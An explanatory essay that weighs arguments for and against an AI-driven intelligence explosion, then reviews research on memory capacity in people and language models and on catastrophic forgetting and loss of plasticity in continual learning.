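The growth equation replaces *R* with *S*, which is valid only when AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, their pace can hold back the rest. Partial automation would help, because people would move to the remaining tasks. Eth and Davidson calculate that if AI did 95% of the tasks, the last 5% would get 20 times as much human effort as before. This large gain would again happen only once.

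The equation also assumes that a fixed stock of computers is enough. AIs doing research would need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and past improvements in software came while computing power was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, though this helps less if experiments have to grow with the leading models to stay useful.

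For faster learning to feed on itself, there must also be better learning methods left to find. Eth and Davidson argue that there are, by comparing machines with brains. They put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, which comes to about 10^24 over the 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) it takes to grow up and learn a profession. In 2025, developers used close to 10^26 operations to train the largest models, about a hundred times as many. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that far more efficient learning is possible, though it doesn't show how hard the methods would be to discover.

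The assumption I would expect most readers to miss is that many researchers can stand in for better ones.

 

Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its alternative model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. In this model, greater efficiency allows more copies to run but doesn't widen the range of tasks they can do.

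Ord agrees that a model of efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion, but he concludes, more worryingly, that the model is something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and presumably would whenever that was more productive. Both points can be right because they apply to different stages. If the copies are already as good as the best human researchers, as Eth and Davidson assume at the start, the comparison with students is much weaker. Before that stage, adding copies of a weaker system may do little to produce the first one that is good enough.

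## The case that growth stays bounded

Most sceptics of an intelligence explosion accept that AI can help with AI research but doubt that the gains will keep compounding. They disagree about what would stop the compounding.

### A mind and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation Yudkowsky founded.)

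Chollet argues that a mind works only as part of a larger system, which includes a body, an upbringing, a culture and a stock of tools. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known perhaps 5,000 words and had nothing to read. Improving only the brain is therefore like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. Chollet adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI, and he thinks such an AI will be no more able to build its own successor than any one person is.

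Yudkowsky agrees that every learner needs some experience, but sees no reason why it should need much. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It passed the best human players in three days, although they had centuries of recorded games to study. He also argues that the differences between geniuses and other people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do, because all human brains have nearly the same size and design. Similarly, the abilities of the smartest chimpanzees wouldn't show that humans can build rockets.

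Go is a favourable example because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and the program needs no environment beyond a board and an opponent. Software research is more like Go than medicine is, since much of it happens inside a computer. Chollet's objection is therefore weakest against the software loop, which Davidson and colleagues expect to start first.

### Whether intelligence is a single scale

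Chollet also says there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when results are averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that this use of a trivial theorem had "profoundly annoyed" him.

Yudkowsky answers the argument from the no-free-lunch theorem by comparing two programs that predict coin flips. One always gives heads a 73% chance. The other uses Laplace's rule of succession, which, after *M* heads and *N* tails, puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2). It starts at 50%, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it reaches about 67%. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the first program does better at the start, but the second nearly catches up within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the second program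 adapts while the first keeps predicting 73%. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and in most of them the past doesn't help predict the future. In a world with patterns, a more general learner can do well at many more tasks and lose little on each.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects the common picture of intelligence as a ladder with animals below us and superhuman AI above, because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on one. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly thinks that minds combine many separate abilities, and that engineers who improve some of them have to give up others. He therefore expects a growing variety of machine minds, each better than people at some things but none better at everything.

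Part of Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet also applies to Kelly. Humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't, and this difference matters whatever one calls it. The feedback argument also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, since Chalmers's version requires only one ability that amplifies itself, and skill at AI research could be such an ability.

Kelly's point is a stronger objection to the next step, the inference from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in every field. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls that inference almost the default story of AI progress. It needs its own evidence, because a system could become superb at improving its coding scores and remain mediocre at diplomacy.

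Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be close to the maximum. He offers no evidence that we are, and he himself says machines exceed us in arithmetic and recall. Yudkowsky accepts that physics sets limits, but compares the argument to saying a supernova is harmless because its heat is finite.

### Discoveries that get harder

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake" in 2011. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, because every closer look reveals more variation. Allen was responding to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he saw three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent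 from scratch. He thought the first was unlikely by 2045.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Developers have since taken the third route with language models, which they can train without understanding the brain or even the finished network. So the limits on brain science have not held AI back much.

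The broader claim that improving a mind gets harder as the mind gets better still stands. Naam, whom Gwern quotes, suggested that the difficulty might rise with the square of the intelligence or even exponentially.

In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says science as a whole shows the same pattern. Science already improves itself, he says, because discoveries lead to computers and the internet, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet progress stays linear while the number of scientists grows exponentially. He cites Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years and found that the ratings stayed roughly flat. Chollet calls his conclusion about AI an intuition, not a proof.

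Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently, and blames bureaucracy. There are two better reasons to doubt that the flat line is strong evidence about AI. Chollet himself suggests that the resources put into science adjust to keep progress steady, because scientists expect steady progress. If so, the line doesn't show what would happen if millions of researchers arrived at once. Ratings of significance can also hide exponential growth. If experts gave every doubling of computer power the same score, the line would be flat even while computer power kept doubling.

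Chollet goes further and says that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time. This refutes Chollet's claim as stated, but exponential growth can still be too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

### Growth that has to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he questions whether their growth would then keep accelerating until they were several orders of magnitude beyond us. Rapid growth often stops. World population, for example, had been growing faster and faster when a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off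 at around 11 billion by 2100.

He thinks so unusual a claim needs unusually good evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else, as in Amdahl's law.
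- Physical limits get in the way. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

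The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because players' strength is measured in Elo ratings. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. This objection doesn't apply to weather forecasts, whose accuracy isn't measured on a logarithmic scale.

Thorstad's strongest argument is his reply to the other side's evidence. He says that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from one moment in history, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

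Bostrom's model has a more serious problem. Bostrom calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort each further gain requires. To get faster-than-exponential growth, he supposes that AI would double in capability every 18 months under constant effort. That is roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But Moore's law required growing effort. Thorstad cites economists who found that keeping that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

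That figure refutes Bostrom's assumption, but it also shows that an explosion could happen despite a large fall in research productivity. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or between 21 and 22 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count, so *r* in the growth equation would be about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on better chips, growth would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. This calculation ignores the rising cost of factories, and it measures transistors, not intelligence. Still, a sceptic has to show that returns diminish fast enough to push *r* below 1.

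Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reply to such criticism in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong growth assumptions with evidence from machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, arguing that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that it is credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety within a short time. Thorstad makes a good case against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but his case does much less to rule out a few years of very fast progress.

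### Friction in the laboratory and outside it

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks AI self-improvement has already begun but will be wasteful. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he writes that explosive growth needs a closed loop that amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He allows that AI may still become able to replace most remote workers.

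One obstacle to growth is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. According to Lambert, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills. He also remembers that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, software that was supposed to design models automatically, but it never changed his job.

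Adding agents also creates friction. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. The agents are also so alike that they tend to propose the same solutions. The last source of friction he lists is company politics over who gets computing power, which even he considers minor.

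In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, its co-author imagines a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies start with the same ideas but can retrain and develop new ones, whereas a company that keeps hiring people eventually runs out of engineers as good as Ava. He concludes that research effort should grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies. A commenter replies that this might hold for a couple of extra Avas, but a large company of them would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots. The commenter's argument is stronger if the copies stay identical, but how far retraining would make them differ is an open question.

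But waste alone doesn't keep growth linear. Yudkowsky himself guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, but had no faster computers, might speed up progress by only 50 times. That would waste 95% of the extra thinking and still bring 50 years of progress every year. Lambert doesn't estimate how large his losses are, so his argument supports a slower loop better than linear growth. His point about narrow scores is harder to answer. In an early test that Salvaggio describes, AI agents managed the engineering of research projects but failed to recognise when an approach wasn't working.

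In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that conditions outside the laboratory will slow AI's impact. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products, which can go only as fast as people and institutions change. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because the owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals might similarly take years to rely on a medical AI, even a highly capable one.

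This is a strong reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but AI companies can adopt their own products much faster than hospitals can. Salvaggio reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Slow adoption by customers could still hold back research, because AI companies spend enormous sums on chips and need revenue to buy more. Weak demand would eventually leave their AI researchers short of computing power.

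### Where the two sides part

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a split between people who expect human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in under a year and people who think practical obstacles will make it take much longer. The two sides disagree about how soon limits begin to matter. Yudkowsky accepts that growth must end when a system runs out of matter and usable energy, and Thorstad does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

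| Disputed point | Growth is more likely to keep compounding if | Growth is more likely to slow if |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Storing more experience makes a system better at new problems | Storing more mainly improves recall |
| Continual learning | Systems can absorb new experience without losing old skills | Lasting improvement still requires long rounds of retraining |
| Data | AI-generated material and practice can replace human writing | Useful new data has to come from people or from the physical world |
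| Computing power | AI researchers can get more out of the same chips | Progress depends on ever larger experiments |
| Learning methods | Better methods appear faster than the search for them gets harder | The remaining improvements are too small or too hard to find |
| The outside world | Better reasoning and simulation can replace most slow experiments | Experiments, institutions and the limits of prediction set the pace |
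| Strength of the loop | Each generation of AI speeds up research more than the last | AI gives research a boost that then levels off |

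## Whether remembering everything makes a better learner

A hard disk stores data for years almost without error, but learns nothing from it. To learn, a system also has to retrieve stored items when they become useful and to generalise, which means drawing conclusions from old cases that hold for new ones. People who expect a machine that never forgets to outgrow human ability are counting on generalisation, because they expect the machine to solve new problems.

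### People who forget very little

In the 1920s, the Soviet journalist Solomon Shereshevsky was scolded for taking no notes at a meeting, and then repeated the speech word for word. He afterwards met the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, who tested him over some thirty years and found that he could, within minutes, memorise formulas, large tables and poems in languages he did not speak. *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) reports that he forgot things only by willing himself to, and that he remembered single occasions in great detail but could not generalise across them. We can't tell from one case whether his memory caused this difficulty.

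Researchers have since found almost a hundred people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM), who can recall nearly every day of their lives from late childhood onwards. Given a date, they can usually say what day of the week it was and what they did. The first person identified with HSAM, a woman known as AJ, called her remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting".

*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of people with this kind of memory. Their intelligence was generally in the normal range, and their creative and critical thinking did not differ measurably from other people's. In one study, the experimenter chatted with each participant and told a story of his own. When tested later, the HSAM participants recalled what they had said about themselves much better than others did, but recalled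 the experimenter's story no better. They also remembered no more than others about a day one week earlier. Their advantage appeared after a month and was still there after ten years, so they seem to forget less rather than take in more.

These groups were small, with 33 people at most, and Talbot and colleagues warn that finding no difference does not prove there is none. Even so, a large gain in general ability, or a handicap as severe as Shereshevsky's, would probably have shown up. People with HSAM scored lower on flexible thinking, especially on tolerance for ambiguity, but most of their other abilities were normal, so it seems that someone can have a huge memory for their own life and an otherwise ordinary mind.

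Highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) isn't a perfect recording. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda, LePort and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of 20 people with HSAM and a comparison group. In one task, participants studied a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later said whether "sleep" was on it. Both groups falsely recognised such words. In another, participants saw a photographic slideshow and then received misleading information about it, and the HSAM group picked up more false details than the comparison group. When National Geographic asked Patihis about the concern over sample size, he replied that it would have mattered more if one group had shown no false memories at all. That is a fair defence of the finding that people with HSAM are not immune to false memories, but the finding that they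 are more easily misled is shakier.

A file on a disk does not pick up false details in this way, so the human cases are only rough evidence about a machine with exact recall. But they give no reason to expect that better storage alone would make such a machine more intelligent.

### Forgetting as an aid to generalisation

Richards and Frankland propose that forgetting is useful in itself, because the world changes and experience is noisy. They doubt the common assumption that brains forget because they run out of room. The human brain has 80 to 90 billion neurons, and by one estimate a tenth of them could reliably store about a billion separate memories, enough for a new one every two and a half seconds for 80 years.

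Their evidence on change comes from animals. In one experiment, researchers taught flies that one of two odours came with a shock, then swapped the odours. Flies learned the swap less well when the researchers had slowed their forgetting, and better when they forgot faster. In another experiment, mice learned where a platform lay in a pool. Those that grew extra neurons afterwards tended to forget the location, but they found the platform sooner once the researchers had moved it. A similar test with smells showed that the extra neurons helped only when the new lesson contradicted the old one, because they reduced interference from outdated information rather than making the mice better learners in general.

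Noise causes a different problem, called overfitting. A model that matches its past data too closely picks up random quirks in the data and predicts new cases badly. In Richards and Frankland's example, someone who remembered the exact pattern on every football they had seen would be less prepared for the next one than someone who remembered only that footballs are usually made of pentagons and hexagons.

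Machine-learning engineers deal with overfitting through regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a model simple. A common one, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If the fraction is 0.1%, a weight that training no longer reinforces loses half its value in 693 steps. Training keeps reinforcing the weights for a pattern found in thousands of examples, but a quirk of one example tends to fade because its weights are reinforced only when that example reappears.

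There is also a way to put this in terms of probability. Let *D* be the data and *W* a setting of the weights. Perfect recall means choosing the *W* that makes the remembered data most probable, P(*D* | *W*). Regularised training chooses the *W* that is most probable given the data:

P(*W* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The last factor is larger for simple settings of the weights, so training selects a complicated setting only if it fits much more of the data.

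Richards and Frankland compare weight decay to the weakening of connections in the brain, and two related techniques to the loss of connections and the growth of new neurons. The comparison is suggestive, but one of their examples is ambiguous. Soon after a shock, rats fear only the place where it happened. Later they also fear a different place, unless researchers block one of the chemical processes behind forgetting. Richards and Frankland count this spread of fear as useful generalisation, but it might equally be a blurred memory, since the rats were never harmed in the other place.

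Forgetting may also be only one route to generalisation. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* describes another, in which the brain identifies a feature that recurs across many memories and strengthens it without first losing the details. A computer can easily combine the two routes. Weight decay simplifies the network, but the developer keeps the training data and can go back to them whenever a detail turns out to matter. Old information need not mislead a machine either, if each record is dated and the machine takes the date into account. Richards and Frankland give a good reason not to let every detail shape a learner's judgement, but no reason to delete the details.

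### Rare cases worth keeping

Sometimes a learner has to memorise. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) is about systems that label examples, such as by naming the bird in a photograph. Feldman says a system has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the full data, but would be unlikely to do so if that one example had been left out. He argues that such memorisation, though it sounds like overfitting, may be necessary for accuracy close to the best possible, because many real datasets have a "long tail" of rare cases that appear only once or twice.

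Suppose an AI learns to identify birds from a collection of photographs in which 500 species appear only once each, and such species make up 5% of the photographs it must identify later. If it ignores these single examples as noise, it will misidentify most of that 5%. Memorising them lets it recognise at least the birds that look much like them. Some of the examples will be mislabelled, and the AI often cannot tell these from genuine rarities, so it has to memorise some useless labels to keep the useful ones.

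The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that if too many labels are wrong, memorising them can do more harm than good, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that a system can combine rare things it has memorised. For instance, a system that had seen one photograph of a rare owl and many of birds in snow might recognise the owl in snow.

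Feldman's result and the case for forgetting can both be right, because a learner does well to drop the incidental details of common things and keep the rare cases that will come up again. A large memory therefore gives a machine an advantage with rare cases. A doctor may see a certain disease once in a career or never, while a model may have been trained on many published cases of it.

### How much the weights can hold

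In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings to measure how much information their weights can hold. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it.

Each of their strings had 64 tokens (the pieces into which a program cuts text), and each token was a random choice from 2,048. It takes 11 bits to specify one such choice, because 2^11 is 2,048, so a string contains 704 bits. Morris and colleagues then calculated how many bits it would take to write the strings down with the trained model's help. If the model predicted every token with certainty, the answer would be zero, and the model would have stored everything. If it could only guess, each token would still take 11 bits, and the model would have stored nothing. For *N* strings:

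bits stored = 704 × *N* − bits still needed with the model's help

As the number of strings grew, the amount a model stored rose and then stopped at a ceiling roughly proportional to its number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Each weight took up 16 bits of computer memory, and doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

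Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both the 3.6 bits and an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from made-up facts, and treats 2 to 4 as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got only 0.78 bits. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. They also measured it on models with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to a model 50,000 times as large is an extrapolation.

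With that caution, a model with a trillion weights would hold 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, or 133 times as much. It would be 240 times the model's capacity at 2 bits per weight, and more than 600 times at 0.78 bits.

The size of the raw text exaggerates the gap because text is repetitive. If a very good compression program could store each letter in one bit, the 60 terabytes would shrink to 7.5. (Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, which is less than four bits per token and so closer to the size of compressed text than plain text.) Even then, the text would be about 17 times too big for the weights. A model would need roughly 17 trillion weights to store all of it, and would have no room for anything else.

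Today's models cannot keep a perfect record of their training text in their weights. Training has to keep what helps to predict many passages and drop most of the rest, which may be part of why it works. When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to real text, models trained on small collections memorised individual passages. Predictions of unseen text got worse as a collection approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once it exceeded it. One theory they offer is that a model that can no longer store items separately has to share information between them. If so, limited storage would help a network generalise, much as Richards and Frankland think forgetting helps a brain.

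### The brain's storage by two measures

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimated how much usable information an adult holds in long-term memory. Several methods gave figures around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes one method, which drew on experiments where people studied pictures, words or music and then took a test. They retained about two bits per second of study, whatever the material. At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day would accumulate about three billion bits over 70 years, before any forgetting. Such estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so.

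*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews decades of measurements of perception, action and thought, and estimates the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. If a person stored all of that for 70 years of waking life, it would fill less than two gigabytes.

Measurements of synapses, the connections between neurons, give a much larger number. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) examined synapses in a rat's hippocampus. Some pairs of synapses joined the same two cells and so had the same history of activity. The two synapses in each pair were very nearly the same size, which implies that the brain sets a synapse's strength precisely. Bartol and colleagues concluded that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable strengths, equivalent to 4.7 bits. If that holds for people, and if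 a human brain has 100 trillion synapses that can all vary independently, the total is about 59 terabytes.

| | How the figure arises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| What an adult usably remembers | Landauer's billion bits | 125 megabytes |
| A model with a trillion weights | 3.6 bits per weight | 450 gigabytes |
| The synapses of a human brain | 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 terabytes |
| A training set of 15 trillion tokens | 4 bytes per token | 60 terabytes |

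The model holds 3,600 times as much as a person by Landauer's measure, but the brain holds 130 times as much as the model by the synapse measure. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Landauer counted what people could show they knew, while the other figures describe what the hardware could hold. Still, if Landauer is even roughly right, people reach expert skill with remembered information that would fit on a cheap memory card, so their ability can't come from how much they store. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than its memories need.

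### Finding the right item

Instead of keeping everything in its weights, a machine can save documents, notes and records of its own work on ordinary disks, where capacity is cheap and copies are exact, and look them up when it needs them. The limit of a few bits per weight then no longer restricts how much it can store, but it still has to find the right item among everything it has saved.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that this is also what mainly limits human memory. In their account, a memory has a value, which is its content, and a key, which serves as its address. A question, or query, goes to the keys, much as a reader looks for a subject in a book's index before turning to the page. The attention mechanism inside language models works in a similar way. It scores how well the query matches each key and returns a blend of the values:

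result = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is a stored value, and each *a* is larger when its corresponding key is closer to the query. Returning only the best match would be ideal if queries and keys were exact, but otherwise a small error could retrieve the wrong memory. Blending several matches makes the result more stable but also mixes in unrelated content.

Finding the right memory gets harder as the store grows. Suppose a machine has saved a million notes, one of which answers its question, and its search wrongly accepts one in every thousand irrelevant notes. The search returns the right note along with about a thousand others. With a billion notes, it returns about a million others, far more than a model can read at one time. To keep the number of irrelevant results at a thousand, the search has to become a thousand times more selective without missing the right note.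 A machine that never deletes anything therefore needs a search that keeps improving as it saves more notes.

Better indexing can deal with much of this when the question and the answer use the same words. The hardest cases are those where the words differ. For example, the equation economists use to price stock options can be rewritten as the one physicists use for heat flow, but a search for "option prices" would miss the heat equation in even a complete archive of physics papers. To find it, the searcher has to recognise that the two problems have the same structure, which again requires generalisation. A language model's ability to generalise depends mostly on its weights, which don't change when it saves more notes.

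## Whether AI systems can keep learning without forgetting

A released language model's weights stay fixed, so it has the same skills after a million conversations as on its first day. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

Developers could keep training an AI system after release. With ordinary methods, though, that would cause catastrophic forgetting, and after enough tasks a network can also lose much of its ability to learn anything new.

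### How new learning overwrites old

A network with only two weights could predict whether food is coming. It adds the first weight if a bell rings and the second if a light is on, and the total is its prediction. A prediction of 1 means food and 0 means no food.

In task A, the bell rings alone and food follows. Training raises the bell weight from 0 to 1 and leaves the light weight at 0. In task B, the bell and the light come together and no food follows. The network predicts 1 instead of 0, so training lowers both weights by equal amounts until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The network now predicts 0 for task B. But when the bell rings alone it predicts 0.5, so it has lost half of what it learned in task A.

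A bell weight of 1 and a light weight of −1 would have solved both tasks. Training did not reach this solution because the bell never rings alone in task B, so the error did not reflect the harm done by lowering the bell weight.

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how neural networks can forget what they have learned when they are trained on something new. Large language models have far more weights than those networks, but according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they still forget in this way. For example, *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) reports that training a model to absorb one text often damages its general ability to follow instructions.

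### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. If the bell sometimes rings alone during task B, training settles on 1 and −1. Replay works well, but the amount of old material grows with every task. Suppose a developer receives 100 equal batches of data, one after another, and retrains on everything so far each time. The developer then processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 batches instead of 100. Replaying only a sample of the old data takes less computation but protects less against forgetting.

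Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that does not need the old data. They took the idea from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, and if researchers erase those synapses the mouse loses the skill. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, similarly makes the weights that matter most to an old task harder to change. While the network learns task B, training minimises this quantity:

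error on task B + the sum over all weights of (*λ*/2) × *F*ᵢ × (*w*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

Here *w*ᵢ is the current value of a weight and *a*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. *F*ᵢ measures how much the weight matters to task A, and *λ* sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

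In the bell example, *F* is 1 for the bell weight and 0 for the light weight, which task A never used. So the light weight can fall freely to −1 while the bell weight returns to 1. If both springs were equally stiff (with *F* = 1 for both and *λ* = 2), training would stop with the bell weight at 0.75 and the light weight at −0.25. The network would have forgotten a quarter of task A and learned only half of task B. Similarly, when Kirkpatrick and colleagues protected all weights equally in a real network, it forgot less but could not learn the new task properly.

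They also trained one network on ten Atari video games in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, while with elastic weight consolidation the network learned to play several games. In a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on simpler image tasks that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. This slowing is likely to increase as the network learns more tasks, because each task holds more weights near their old values and the number of weights stays the same.

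Another remedy is to give each task its own module and freeze the old ones. This protects the old skills, but the system grows with every task, it has to pick the right module, and what one module learns doesn't automatically help the others. Running separate weights can also waste computing power, because chips run a large model efficiently only when thousands of requests use the same weights at once. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that one person running a private version of a whole model might use computing power over 100 times less efficiently. Small add-on modules would avoid much of this waste, if they can hold enough of what the system learns.

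The brain seems to combine fast and slow learning. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes gradually. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent patterns of activity, which helps move memories into the neocortex. An artificial system could likewise store new material in a part that changes quickly and gradually transfer it to a part that changes slowly.

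Behrouz and colleagues at Google built a model called Hope partly on this idea. Different groups of its weights change at different rates, and the slower groups can partly restore what the faster ones forget. Hope imitates the consolidation that happens soon after learning, but not the replay during sleep. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, but present these as proofs of concept. Any such design still has to change the slow weights eventually, which can overwrite some of what they store.

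### Networks that stop learning

Even a network that never had to remember its old tasks could struggle to learn new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether networks can still learn new tasks after a long series of others.

The experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones. For the next pair, it kept all its weights except those in the final layer, which were reset. With 1,000 kinds of thing to choose from, there were about half a million possible pairs. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

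On the early tasks, networks got up to 88% of the new images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a far simpler kind that can only add up weighted inputs, and some did worse.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, starting with five and adding five more at a time. It kept training on all the earlier images, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Its previous training helped at first, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100 kinds.

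An AI system can get worse with more practice. In one experiment, a simulated robot shaped like an ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning on a floor that never changed. Its walking improved for about three million steps of the simulation, then got sharply worse, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

Many units (artificial neurons) in these networks had gone dormant, meaning they almost never responded to anything. The rest had become too similar to one another, and the weights had often grown large. In a further test, bigger networks lost less of their ability to learn, but even the biggest lost some.

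Dohare and colleagues fixed the problem by adding one procedure to ordinary training, which they call continual backpropagation:

1. The program keeps a running average of how much each unit contributes to the next layer. It multiplies the size of the unit's output by the size of its outgoing weights.
2. Every so often, it picks the unit that contributes least and gives it new random incoming weights.
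3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb anything the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because a unit that contributes nothing would otherwise be the next to go.

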